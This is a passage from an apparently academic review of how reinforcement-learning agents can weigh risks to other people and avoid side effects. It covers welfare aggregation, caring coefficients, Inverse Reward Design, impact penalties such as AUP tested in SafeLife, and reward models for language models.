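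The shared and concentrated risks have the same distribution of total loss, 100 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. A law-invariant measure of total loss depends only on that distribution, so it gives both risks the same score, even though each person loses at most 1 unit under the shared risk and the concentrated risk could ruin somebody.

The order of the calculation also matters when we focus on the worst-off person. We can average each person's losses across outcomes and take the highest average, or we can take the largest individual loss in each outcome and average those. For the scattered risk, the first method gives 0.05 and the second gives 0.99. An instruction to be "cautious about everyone" therefore doesn't yet specify an objective.

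### Fair chances or fair outcomes?

Economists have argued about this for decades. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, concluded that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. A person's utility here measures how well off they are, on a scale where its expected value measures their interest in a gamble. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, explains that the theorem rests on two requirements. The evaluator must rank risky prospects by the expected value of some measure of social welfare. The evaluator must also respect the Pareto principle, which here means preferring a prospect that gives everyone a higher expected utility. Social welfare then has to take the form

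$$W = c + \sum_i a_i u_i.$$

If losses are in units of utility and everyone has the same weight, all three risks have an expected loss of 5, and the evaluator has no reason to prefer one to another. Anyone who ranks them differently must either give up one of the requirements, weight people unequally, or deny that the losses are in units of utility.

An agent that minimizes the CVaR of the total can violate the Pareto principle. Suppose the alternative to the shared risk is a certain loss of 0.9 for everybody. Each person's expected loss would be 18 times as large, but the CVaR of the total would fall from 100 to 90, so the agent would choose the certain loss. That choice might be right if the people were that cautious, but then their utilities should already reflect their caution. If they aren't that cautious, the designer is imposing caution that none of them shares.

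Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the theorem on different grounds. In his example, which Fleurbaey retells, an evaluator can give a prize to Ann or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. If the winner's utility is 4 and the loser's is 0, the sum is 4 either way, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. The concentrated risk raises the same issue. If a lottery picks who faces it, the highest expected loss of any one person falls from 5 to 0.05, but the expected value of the largest loss is still 5.

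Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) describe a literature divided between two approaches. An ex ante approach applies a concern for equality to each person's expected utility, so the lottery counts as an improvement. An ex post approach measures the welfare of each possible outcome, taking its inequality into account, and then averages across outcomes, so the lottery makes no difference.

Fleurbaey objects that an ex ante approach can approve a change that is certain to turn out badly. He imagines a change in climate that will harm either the low latitudes or the high ones. Suppose two regions each have a welfare of 5, and the change will leave one with 11 and the other with 0, each equally likely to lose. Each region's expected welfare rises to 5.5, so an agent that maximizes the lowest expected welfare accepts the change. It would refuse if it knew which region would lose, whichever one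 that was.

The usual ex post approach has the same fault as the CVaR of the total. It passes each person's utility through a concave function φ before averaging, which makes the evaluator more cautious than the people affected even when they all share the same fate. Fleurbaey's solution is to convert each outcome back into units of utility before averaging over outcomes:

$$W = \sum_s \pi_s\, \varphi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varphi(u_i^s)\Big)$$

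Here π_s is the probability of outcome s. The term after it is the "equally distributed equivalent", the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. Suppose each of our 100 people starts with 100 units and φ is the square root. The loss per person is then 0.0500 for the shared risk, 0.0501 for the scattered risk and 0.0995 for the concentrated one. By this measure the shared risk is slightly better than the scattered one, whereas by the CVaR of the total it is far worse.

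Fleurbaey acknowledges the practical drawback that the evaluation can depend on the welfare of people the decision doesn't affect, possibly including the dead. An agent using this criterion would have to know how well off everyone is, as well as how its actions affect them.

### Is a catastrophe worse than scattered losses?

Preferring the scattered risk to the shared one is a form of catastrophe aversion. Someone with this preference wants the total number of losses to vary as little as possible for a given expected number.

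Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, credit Keeney with the first formal definition, in 1980. Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion always conflicts with risk equity, the preference for spreading risk evenly, if individual risks are independent. The number of deaths then has variance

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i),$$

where p_i is person i's chance of dying. For a fixed expected number of deaths, this is highest when everyone has the same chance. Suppose we expect one death among two people. If one of them is certain to die, there is exactly one death. If each has an independent chance of one half, the risk is equal, but both die a quarter of the time. To avoid the double death, a planner would have to sacrifice somebody in particular.

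Bernard and colleagues point out that real catastrophes seldom involve independent risks, and they extend the analysis to dependent ones. The conflict can then disappear. For example, if a coin toss decides which of the two people dies, each has a 50% chance of dying and exactly one dies.

Studies of public attitudes have found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe aversion appeals mainly because a disaster for one generation could threaten the existence of the next. If so, the evaluator should count future people's welfare, which makes the additional aversion unnecessary. Likewise, if a shortage of ambulances makes damage rise steeply, the evaluator should include that extra damage in the losses. If a hundred simultaneous injuries overwhelmed the hospital and doubled every loss, the shared risk would have an expected total of 10, and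 an agent that minimized the expected total, with no added aversion, would choose the scattered risk.

This is a good reason for designers to count such knock-on harms directly when they can estimate them. When they can't, a tail measure on the total is a rough substitute, but it also treats a shared loss as a disaster even when the loss causes no knock-on harms.

### Agents that count other people's returns

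Alamdari and colleagues built several of these choices into a learning agent. The agent acts alone, and others use the same surroundings after it finishes. At each step, it receives α₁ times its ordinary reward. When it finishes in state s′, it also receives γα₂F(s′), where F measures how good that state is for the others. Alamdari and colleagues call the weights α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients".

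The agent needs value functions to calculate F. A value function V gives the expected future return of someone who starts from a given state. The agent may not know which value functions are correct, so it assigns each a probability P(V).

The variants of F lead to different behaviour in a small grid world where six agents take turns playing with a doll. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1, and the learning agent must decide where to leave the doll.

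| Variant | F(s′) | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ | Close to most of the others |
| Worst case | $\min_V V(s')$ | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| No worsening | $\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ | Where it was, because moving it would harm one agent |
| Worst-off | $\min_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$ | Not tested in this task |

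In the no-worsening variant, s₀ is the initial state. The agent gets no credit for improving on that state, so this variant comes closest to avoiding side effects. But the agent can still harm one person and make up for it by undoing a harm to another.

The worst-off variant gives each person i a separate caring coefficient, α_i. When returns are negative, as they are in these tasks, a larger α_i makes person i more likely to be the one the agent tries to help. But when returns are positive, a larger α_i oddly makes person i less likely to get help, because it makes them look better off.

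These variants also mix the two orders of aggregation. Each V is an average over whatever happens after the agent finishes. The agent takes the minimum of these averages, then averages that minimum over the states in which its run might end. If the scattered risk occurred after the agent finished, the worst-off variant would score it at 0.05 per person, in line with the ex ante approach. If it occurred during the run, and the losses affected the value functions, the score would be 0.99.

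Most of the experiments with caring coefficients use a grid world where agents collect wood and a hammer, then need the only key to enter a factory and build a box. In one version, two agents work at the same time and the second follows a fixed policy. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ below about 0.011, the learning agent leaves with the key. It gets −24, and the other gets −123 because it can't finish. When α₂ is between that threshold and 1, the learning agent returns the key. This lowers its own return by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so the threshold is 1/90. When α₂ is above 1, the learning agent waits for the other to use the key first. It then gets −33 and the other gets −25, the same total as when it uses the key first and returns it.

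A tiny weight therefore gives most of the benefit here. Large weights can be wasteful. In another task, one agent loses 20 whenever someone walks through its garden. With a weight of 1 on the gardener, the learning agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take a longer path. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a related workshop paper by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, reports the same pattern in the box-building world. As α₂ rises, the first agent starts to carry extra materials for the second, and eventually the two agents' average reward falls.

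The workshop paper also compares this method with an earlier one that preserves only the agent's own ability to do future tasks. In a simulated kitchen, preparing food leaves traces of peanut. With the earlier method, the agent cleaned up enough for its own needs, but the next cook had an allergy and couldn't use the kitchen. The agent that considered others took one more step to disinfect it. With the earlier method, a tall agent also left the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter one needed an extra step to get it.

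Alamdari and colleagues list several limitations. In the real world, one agent rarely finishes before others start, and they don't address how an agent would obtain realistic value functions for other people. The agent may also have a reason never to finish, because the penalty for what it has done to others comes only at the end. They prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy always finishes. The proof doesn't cover the courier, because the courier earns positive rewards.

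For the courier, α₂ would be a penalty on each unit of harm to the bystander, and a coefficient of 1 would equal the damage price.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) avoids the need for other people's value functions by having the agent use its own. At each step, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and the other party have swapped places, and applies the agent's value function to it. A "selfishness" parameter β sets the weight on the agent's own value, and the imagined state's value gets weight 1 − β.

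In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat. Either could hurt the other in a collision, and hurting the cat removed the only danger to the robot. More selfish robots hurt the cat more often and learned to survive faster, though less selfish ones eventually learned to survive without hurting it. In a second test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less than the one before. The most equal division came at β = 0.5, while a robot with β = 0.25 ended up with less than the human.

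Bussmann and colleagues recognize that rewards don't always transfer, since a robot may benefit from being plugged into a wall socket and a cat would not. The courier has the opposite problem, because a collision harms the bystander but doesn't lower the courier's return. When the courier imagines itself in the bystander's place, it therefore predicts no loss. This kind of empathy can account for a harm missing from the reward only if the robot can suffer that harm itself.

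### Welfare functions that favour the worse off

An agent can also give more weight to people who are doing badly without ignoring everyone else. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, sorts people's payoffs from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$G_w(v) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n$$

This is the generalized Gini index. It gives more weight to people who are worse off, just as some risk measures give more weight to bad outcomes. Weng derives functions of this kind from three principles: identical people should be treated equally, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their ranking, and so is a gain for one person that leaves nobody worse off. Maximizing only the worst-off person's payoff fails the last two, because that payoff may stay the same after such a transfer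 or gain.

Weng trained a traffic-light controller for a simulated intersection with eight lanes. Standard training gave an average wait of 420.72 time steps. Training with the index gave 427.05, about 1.5% longer, but divided the waiting much more fairly between lanes. The index applies to each lane's expected wait, so this approach is ex ante and would give the shared and scattered risks the same score.

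Burgh and Melo also average before they apply the risk measure. Their planner scores the distribution of average outcomes across groups of people with the same observed characteristics, so differences in luck within a group don't affect the score. Risk aversion shifted places towards people with lower welfare in an application to college admissions, but made no difference in one to job training.

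*Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty* (Lobo, Payan and colleagues, 2024) uses the ex post order to assign items to people whose preferences are uncertain. It calculates either total welfare or the welfare of the worst-off group in each possible case, then maximizes the CVaR of that quantity. It uses groups because, in a large population, someone almost always does badly, as under the scattered risk.

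Lobo and colleagues' introductory example shows how easily a tail measure can mislead. Two people each receive one of two items. One assignment pleases at least one person with probability 0.96 and both with probability 0.64. The other is worse on both counts, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, but they conclude that CVaR at 30% favours it. They use the simpler formula, which averages the number of people pleased over all outcomes up to the quantile and gives 0.89 for the better assignment and 0.91 for the worse one. Averaging over exactly the worst 30% of cases gives 0.87 and 0.83, which ranks them correctly.

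### A driving planner with four principles

The most developed attempt to put such principles into a machine is the planner for self-driving cars in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022). At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk R_i that each path creates for every road user. Risk is the chance of a collision times the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends on mass, speed, angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle.

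The planner normally rules out any path above a maximum acceptable risk, such as overtaking a cyclist when it could safely stay behind. It then picks the path with the lowest cost, which includes travel time and comfort as well as these four risk terms:

| Principle | Term | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | Average of R_i over the n road users | Low total risk |
| Equality | Average gap between two people's risks | Similar risks for everybody |
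| Maximin | Greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power of at least 1 | A milder worst injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Sum of r_i R_i, subtracted | Less protection for people who caused the danger |

Here r_i, between 0 and 1, is person i's share of responsibility, for instance for breaking a traffic rule. Most of the planner isn't risk-averse in the way a tail measure is, because R_i is an expected value. Only the maximin term singles out severe harm, regardless of its probability.

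Geisslinger and colleagues tested this ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish one that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's level but significantly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The selfish planner also lowered other people's risk compared with the standard one, presumably because a collision usually harms both parties.

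The simulated accidents give weaker support, because the total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference between the estimated risks and the simulated accidents to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. So the evidence that the ethical planner protects others better than the selfish one comes mainly from the planner's own risk estimates.

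One criticism of these principles is that the equality term can reward the car for endangering someone without helping anybody else. Suppose two people face risks of 0.01 and 0.03. The average and the gap are both 0.02. With equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues used in their simulations, the car tries to minimize the sum of the two, here 0.04. If it raises the lower risk to 0.03, the average rises to 0.03 but the gap disappears, so the sum falls to 0.03. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and Weng's third principle would rule out such a term.

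The responsibility term has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues give it the same weight as the Bayes term so that the car never gains by endangering a responsible person. But as printed, the Bayes term is divided by the number of road users and the responsibility term isn't. With ten road users, someone with a responsibility of 0.2 has a net weight of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so across these two terms the car gains from putting that person at greater risk. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users as well would fix this. The problem didn't show up in the simulations, which left out the responsibility term because the other road users never reacted to the car.

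Geisslinger and colleagues also concede that software can't judge responsibility well. For example, it may not be able to tell whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or fleeing an attacker. Tolksdorf and colleagues complain that earlier planners ignore differences between the parties' perspectives, but this is only partly true of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. It estimates different harms for a cyclist and a car, though it takes the chance of a collision entirely from the predictions of the car it controls.

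### Whom to count, and how much

All these methods need a weight on the agent itself. This is in effect a weight on the firm and its customers, since a robot's return isn't its own welfare. If the weight is zero, the courier has no reason to deliver on time. Geisslinger's Bayes term counts the car as one of n road users, which is at least easy to justify to the others. Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted sum but doesn't specify the weights.

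Equal weights are fair only if everyone's returns are on the same scale, as Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. If a program records one resident's losses in pence and another's in pounds, the average gives the first resident a hundred times too much weight. A worst-off rule may have the same problem, since it may always pick the resident with the larger numbers. The caring coefficients could correct this, but somebody would have to know how to set them. Comparisons are easier when everyone faces the same kind of loss. Weng compares only waiting times, and Geisslinger and colleagues count only physical injury, leaving out property damage and personal characteristics such as age.

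None of the methods helps a person who is missing from the list. Suppose the agent could avoid the shared, scattered and concentrated risks by imposing a guaranteed loss of 100 on someone the designers had left out. Every measure in the table would give this plan a loss of 0, so the agent would choose it no matter how much weight it gave the worst-off. Even careful designers can leave people out. Geisslinger's planner adds up the risks of the road users it has detected, so a child hidden behind a parked van has no term in any of the four principles.

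## Can caution cover harms that nobody listed?

The remedies so far all require somebody to name the harm in advance, by recording it, assigning it a penalty or listing the people whose welfare counts. Some researchers have tried to prevent harms that nobody named, either by making the agent treat its reward as uncertain or by penalizing changes to the world in general.

### Uncertainty about the reward

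A courier robot on the detour doesn't know whether the parcel will be late, but it knows the exact penalty for lateness. Ordinary risk measures deal only with this kind of uncertainty, which is randomness in the return under a fixed reward. The robot could also be uncertain about which reward is right. For example, it might give probability 0.95 to the written reward and 0.05 to one that also subtracts the full 100 for an injury.

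| Route | Written reward | Reward that counts injuries | Average over rewards | Worst case over rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 10 | 5 | 9.75 | 5 |
| Detour | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the robot averages over the two rewards, it still goes through the market. Averaging is the same as planning with one average reward, which here subtracts 5 for an injury instead of 100. The robot would take the detour only if it gave the second reward a probability above 0.1. If it plans for the worst case over rewards, it takes the detour, because the detour's worst-case score is 9.5 and the market's is 5. Risk aversion about which reward is right can therefore give weight to a harm that the written reward omits, but only if at least one candidate reward counts the harm. If none does, the market scores 10 under all of them, and the robot goes there whether it averages or plans for the worst case.

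The designer has to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate. Suppose a program applies CVaR at 5% to the combined distribution of returns. The market now returns −90 only if the robot injures somebody and the second reward is right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Its CVaR is (0.0025 × −90 + 0.0475 × 10) / 0.05 = 5. The detour's CVaR is 0, because its worst 5% of outcomes are all late deliveries, so the robot goes through the market. To protect the bystander, the program has to average over late parcels and injuries first, and only then apply caution to the differences between rewards.

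### The written reward as evidence

Inverse Reward Design, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes a way to get the candidate rewards and their probabilities. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence about what they want in others.

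In their model, each trajectory ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The designer writes weights w̃, which may differ from the true weights w\*. Let φ̃ be the average features the robot produces when it follows w̃ in the training environment M̃. The better this behaviour is by the true weights, the more likely the designer is to have written w̃:

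$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the robot's initial belief, and Z̃(w) adds up the exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Calculating Z̃(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of them or treat the written reward as if it were a set of demonstrations of good behaviour.

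Suppose the courier firm tested its robot in a town without pedestrians. No choice of reward weights would produce injuries there, so the tests carry no information about the weight on injuries, and the robot keeps its initial uncertainty. But if the tests included the market and nobody noticed the injuries, the robot wrongly concludes that injuries probably don't matter. Suppose β = 1, the robot initially thinks the designer is equally likely to care about injuries or not, and either kind of designer could have written a reward with or without an injury term. A designer who cared would have left injuries out only about 1% of the time, compared with 62% for one who didn't, so the probability the robot gives to injuries mattering falls from 50% to under 2%.

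The method helps with situations that were missing from the tests, but not with harms that appeared in the tests and that the designers overlooked. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes it as helpful when the agent meets a state it didn't see in training.

The robot samples reward weights from its belief and picks the trajectory with the best worst case over the sample. The result depends on the reference point from which rewards are measured, because rewards have no natural zero. If we score the courier's routes by their difference from the market route, the market gets 0 under both rewards, while the detour gets −0.5 under one and 4.5 under the other. The detour now has the lower worst case, so the robot goes through the market. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and found that the average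 features from training worked best. For a courier that the firm tested without pedestrians, this reference point favours the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten might exist. In the harder versions, the designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot in these versions had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell.

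Robots that treated the written reward as evidence entered the lava less often than robots that took it literally. In one version, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognized. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily mistake lava for the target.

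The caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They add that the initial belief must include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the features were only the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would represent the true reward well. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the method doesn't scale to large, complex settings.

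### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. In 2019, Mindermann and colleagues developed a version that uses uncertainty this way, asking a person to repeatedly pick the best of several candidate rewards for one training environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended each question to a batch of environments and added a cautious planner.

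In 12-by-12 grids, the 2019 approach performed almost as well as possible after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. With ten environments in each batch, Liampas's version identified it after one question, which required ten answers because the person judges each environment separately. When every new batch introduced unfamiliar features, Liampas's version needed about 40 answers. A program that knew the true reward answered in place of a person, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people would answer.

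The cautious planner chose trajectories with more certain rewards, but while the robot was still unsure of the true reward, this planner earned much less than one that maximized the average. Liampas warns that a robot with a strong enough variance penalty might choose a harmful action because its reward for that action is certain. The courier does this when none of its candidate rewards counts injuries.

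### Penalizing change itself

Methods that penalize risk do nothing to stop an agent breaking vases that its reward ignores, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. Impact measures penalize a broken vase because it is a change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give their common form:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

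R_spec is the written reward. The baseline b_t is the state that would have resulted from a default policy, usually doing nothing. The deviation measure d is the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people are safe if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. An impact measure is meant to do something similar without a list of attributes.

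**Relative reachability** penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. In a world without chance, averaging over all states S gives

$$d_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i} \max\big(0,\; \gamma^{n'_i} - \gamma^{n_i}\big),$$

where n_i is the number of steps the agent needs to reach state i from where it is, and n′_i the number it would need from the baseline state. After the agent breaks a vase, it can never reach a state with the vase intact, so γ^{n_i} is zero for all those states.

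**Attainable utility preservation (AUP)** replaces states with m auxiliary rewards, which may be random, and measures how much an action changes what the agent could earn on them:

$$d_{\text{AUP}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing)\big|$$

Q_i(a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in its current state, and ∅ means doing nothing. The absolute value penalizes gains in ability as well as losses.

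The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues instead adds a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks later:

$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta\, D(s)\sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big]$$

Each future task i is to reach a particular state, and F(i) is the task's probability. Reaching that state takes N_i(s) steps from the agent's state s and N_i(s′) steps from the baseline state s′. D(s) is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before it, and β here sets the importance of future tasks. Without the baseline, the exponent would be N_i(s) alone. The agent would then have a reason to take food from a person about to eat it, because it might need the food for a later task. The maximum removes this reason, since the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been by default. In a deterministic environment, the incentives are the same as with relative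 reachability.

Krakovna and colleagues compared this method with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode in four small grids.

| Bonus | Takes a diner's sushi | Breaks a vase | Traps a box in a corner | Traps boxes while collecting coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
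| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus for returning to the start fails in the last two grids because the task requires an irreversible step. Once the agent has lost the bonus, it has no reason to avoid further damage. The results for future tasks come from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory on a grid with three boxes. A neural-network approximation handled that grid but still averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without a bonus.

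### Results in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a blue area and 1 for each red cell it removes. There are often fragile green patterns nearby, which the designers deliberately left out of the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

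Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On the building task, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum and performance from 0.48 to 0.42. At a penalty of 1.5, side effects fell to 0.13, but performance fell to 0.26.

The simple penalty backfired in levels with "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random. On the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new cells to restore the starting state. On a navigation task, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of levels the agent finished from 64% to 6.7% without reducing its side effects.

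Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a small network that had learned to compress each observation into one number using data from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the standard method, PPO, trained on the written reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
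|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Removal | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building with spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The AUP penalty does not refer to green cells, so these results are the best evidence here that a general penalty can protect something nobody listed. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and results varied between sets of levels. In separate runs on the first task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, instead of 28%. With a large λ, the agent stopped moving.

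### Choosing the baseline, the measure and the strength

Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, so designers of such systems would have to supply a safe default policy themselves.

Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted also gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back, because the vase would have fallen off if the agent had done nothing. The courier could likewise deliver a parcel, collect its reward of 10 and carry the parcel back to the depot.

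Turner and colleagues' formula avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but then the agent may also fail to undo real damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for this when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to shut the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline allows useful undoing while preventing the harmful kind.

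In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes almost everything, so an agent with a large penalty weight λ does nothing. Lowering λ lets the agent act, but the penalty still doesn't separate an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane.

Most deviation measures also ignore whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for the total mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. It would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so required no extra resources.

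Designers often start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. The courier gains 0.5 per trip by using the market and injures somebody on 5% of those trips, so the penalty for an injury has to exceed 10 before the courier takes the detour. A firm that didn't know about the injuries couldn't calculate this threshold.

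### The agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's interests

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method all measure what the agent can still do, not how people are doing. If the courier's state describes only the robot and its parcels, an injury to a bystander makes nothing unreachable, so there is no penalty. If the state also records whether the bystander is unhurt, and the injury is permanent, half of all states become unreachable. Smashing a bottle has the same effect if the state records whether the bottle is intact, so the penalty doesn't reflect how much worse the injury is.

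An injury could even make the robot more capable, for example if frightened pedestrians stayed at home and left the streets clear. Relative reachability ignores such gains. AUP penalizes them, so it might discourage the injury, though for a reason unrelated to the victim. Alamdari and colleagues developed considerate agents in response to this weakness. AUP's auxiliary rewards could also reflect other people's interests, but Lindner and colleagues note that somebody would have to write those rewards and could again leave something out.

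None of these methods works without human input, as this comparison shows.

| Method | What people must still supply | Harm it can miss | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Reward Design | Features or raw observations, the training environment, a range of candidate rewards | Harm that no candidate counts, or that the tests contained unnoticed | Avoids good surprises too |
| Batch active version | The same, plus answers to questions | Harm that the features don't describe | Low reward until it learns what people want |
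| Relative reachability and future tasks | A description of the state, a baseline, and the likely future tasks or a penalty strength | Harm outside the description, or harm that is easy to reverse | None for exact future-task agents in small grids, where the designers set β to allow full reward |
| AUP | A do-nothing action, auxiliary rewards, λ | Harm that leaves the agent's abilities unchanged | Ranges from a gain of 11% to a loss in SafeLife |

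People can supply the missing information in other ways. Lindner and colleagues mention a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent asks a person which features it may change. In another, by Shah and colleagues, the agent infers people's preferences from the state of the world on its arrival. If a room contains an unbroken vase, for example, the people who use the room have probably been taking care not to break it.

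### Work from 2026

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that methods for avoiding side effects use a baseline to measure impact, whereas its own baseline is a standard for judging an agent's performance. The difference matters because a small change can be disastrous and a large one harmless.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to systems such as language models. They replace the agent's own abilities with scores from several overseers, which may be smaller models, and penalize an action if its scores differ from those of a cautious default. The program also adjusts λ during use:

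$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ_t is the loss that follows the action, α is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size. The update is much like the multiplier update in a constrained MDP, and it saves the designer from guessing λ. But λ rises only in response to losses that somebody has defined and observed. If nobody reports the courier's injuries, λ falls and the robot becomes less cautious.

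*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects research on side effects to language-model agents that use software tools. Training on negative examples did no better than ordinary training on good examples alone. None of the trained agents learned to ask when a request didn't make clear which contact the user meant.

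## Do language-model agents leave outsiders' losses out of account?

An assistant that sends a message to the wrong contact may reveal something private about a third person. Whether training discourages this mistake depends on the source of the reward, which for language models is usually people's ratings of answers or an automatic score for completing a task.

### Rewards from ratings and from task scores

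In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number R such that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))}}.$$

Training then adjusts the language model to raise its average R, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) describe text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. An episode is a single answer, with the reward given at the end. The text so far and the added token fully determine the next state, so the return varies only because prompts differ and the model picks its tokens partly at random.

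The episode doesn't include what happens when somebody acts on the answer. Suppose some advice about cleaning products poisons a neighbour one time in a thousand when readers follow it. The reward model gives the advice the same score whether or not anyone is poisoned, so a risk measure on the return can't distinguish the poisoning from the other 999 cases. Any allowance for the danger has to come from the rater's judgement, much as the courier's toll of 5 replaced a charge of 100 for each injury.

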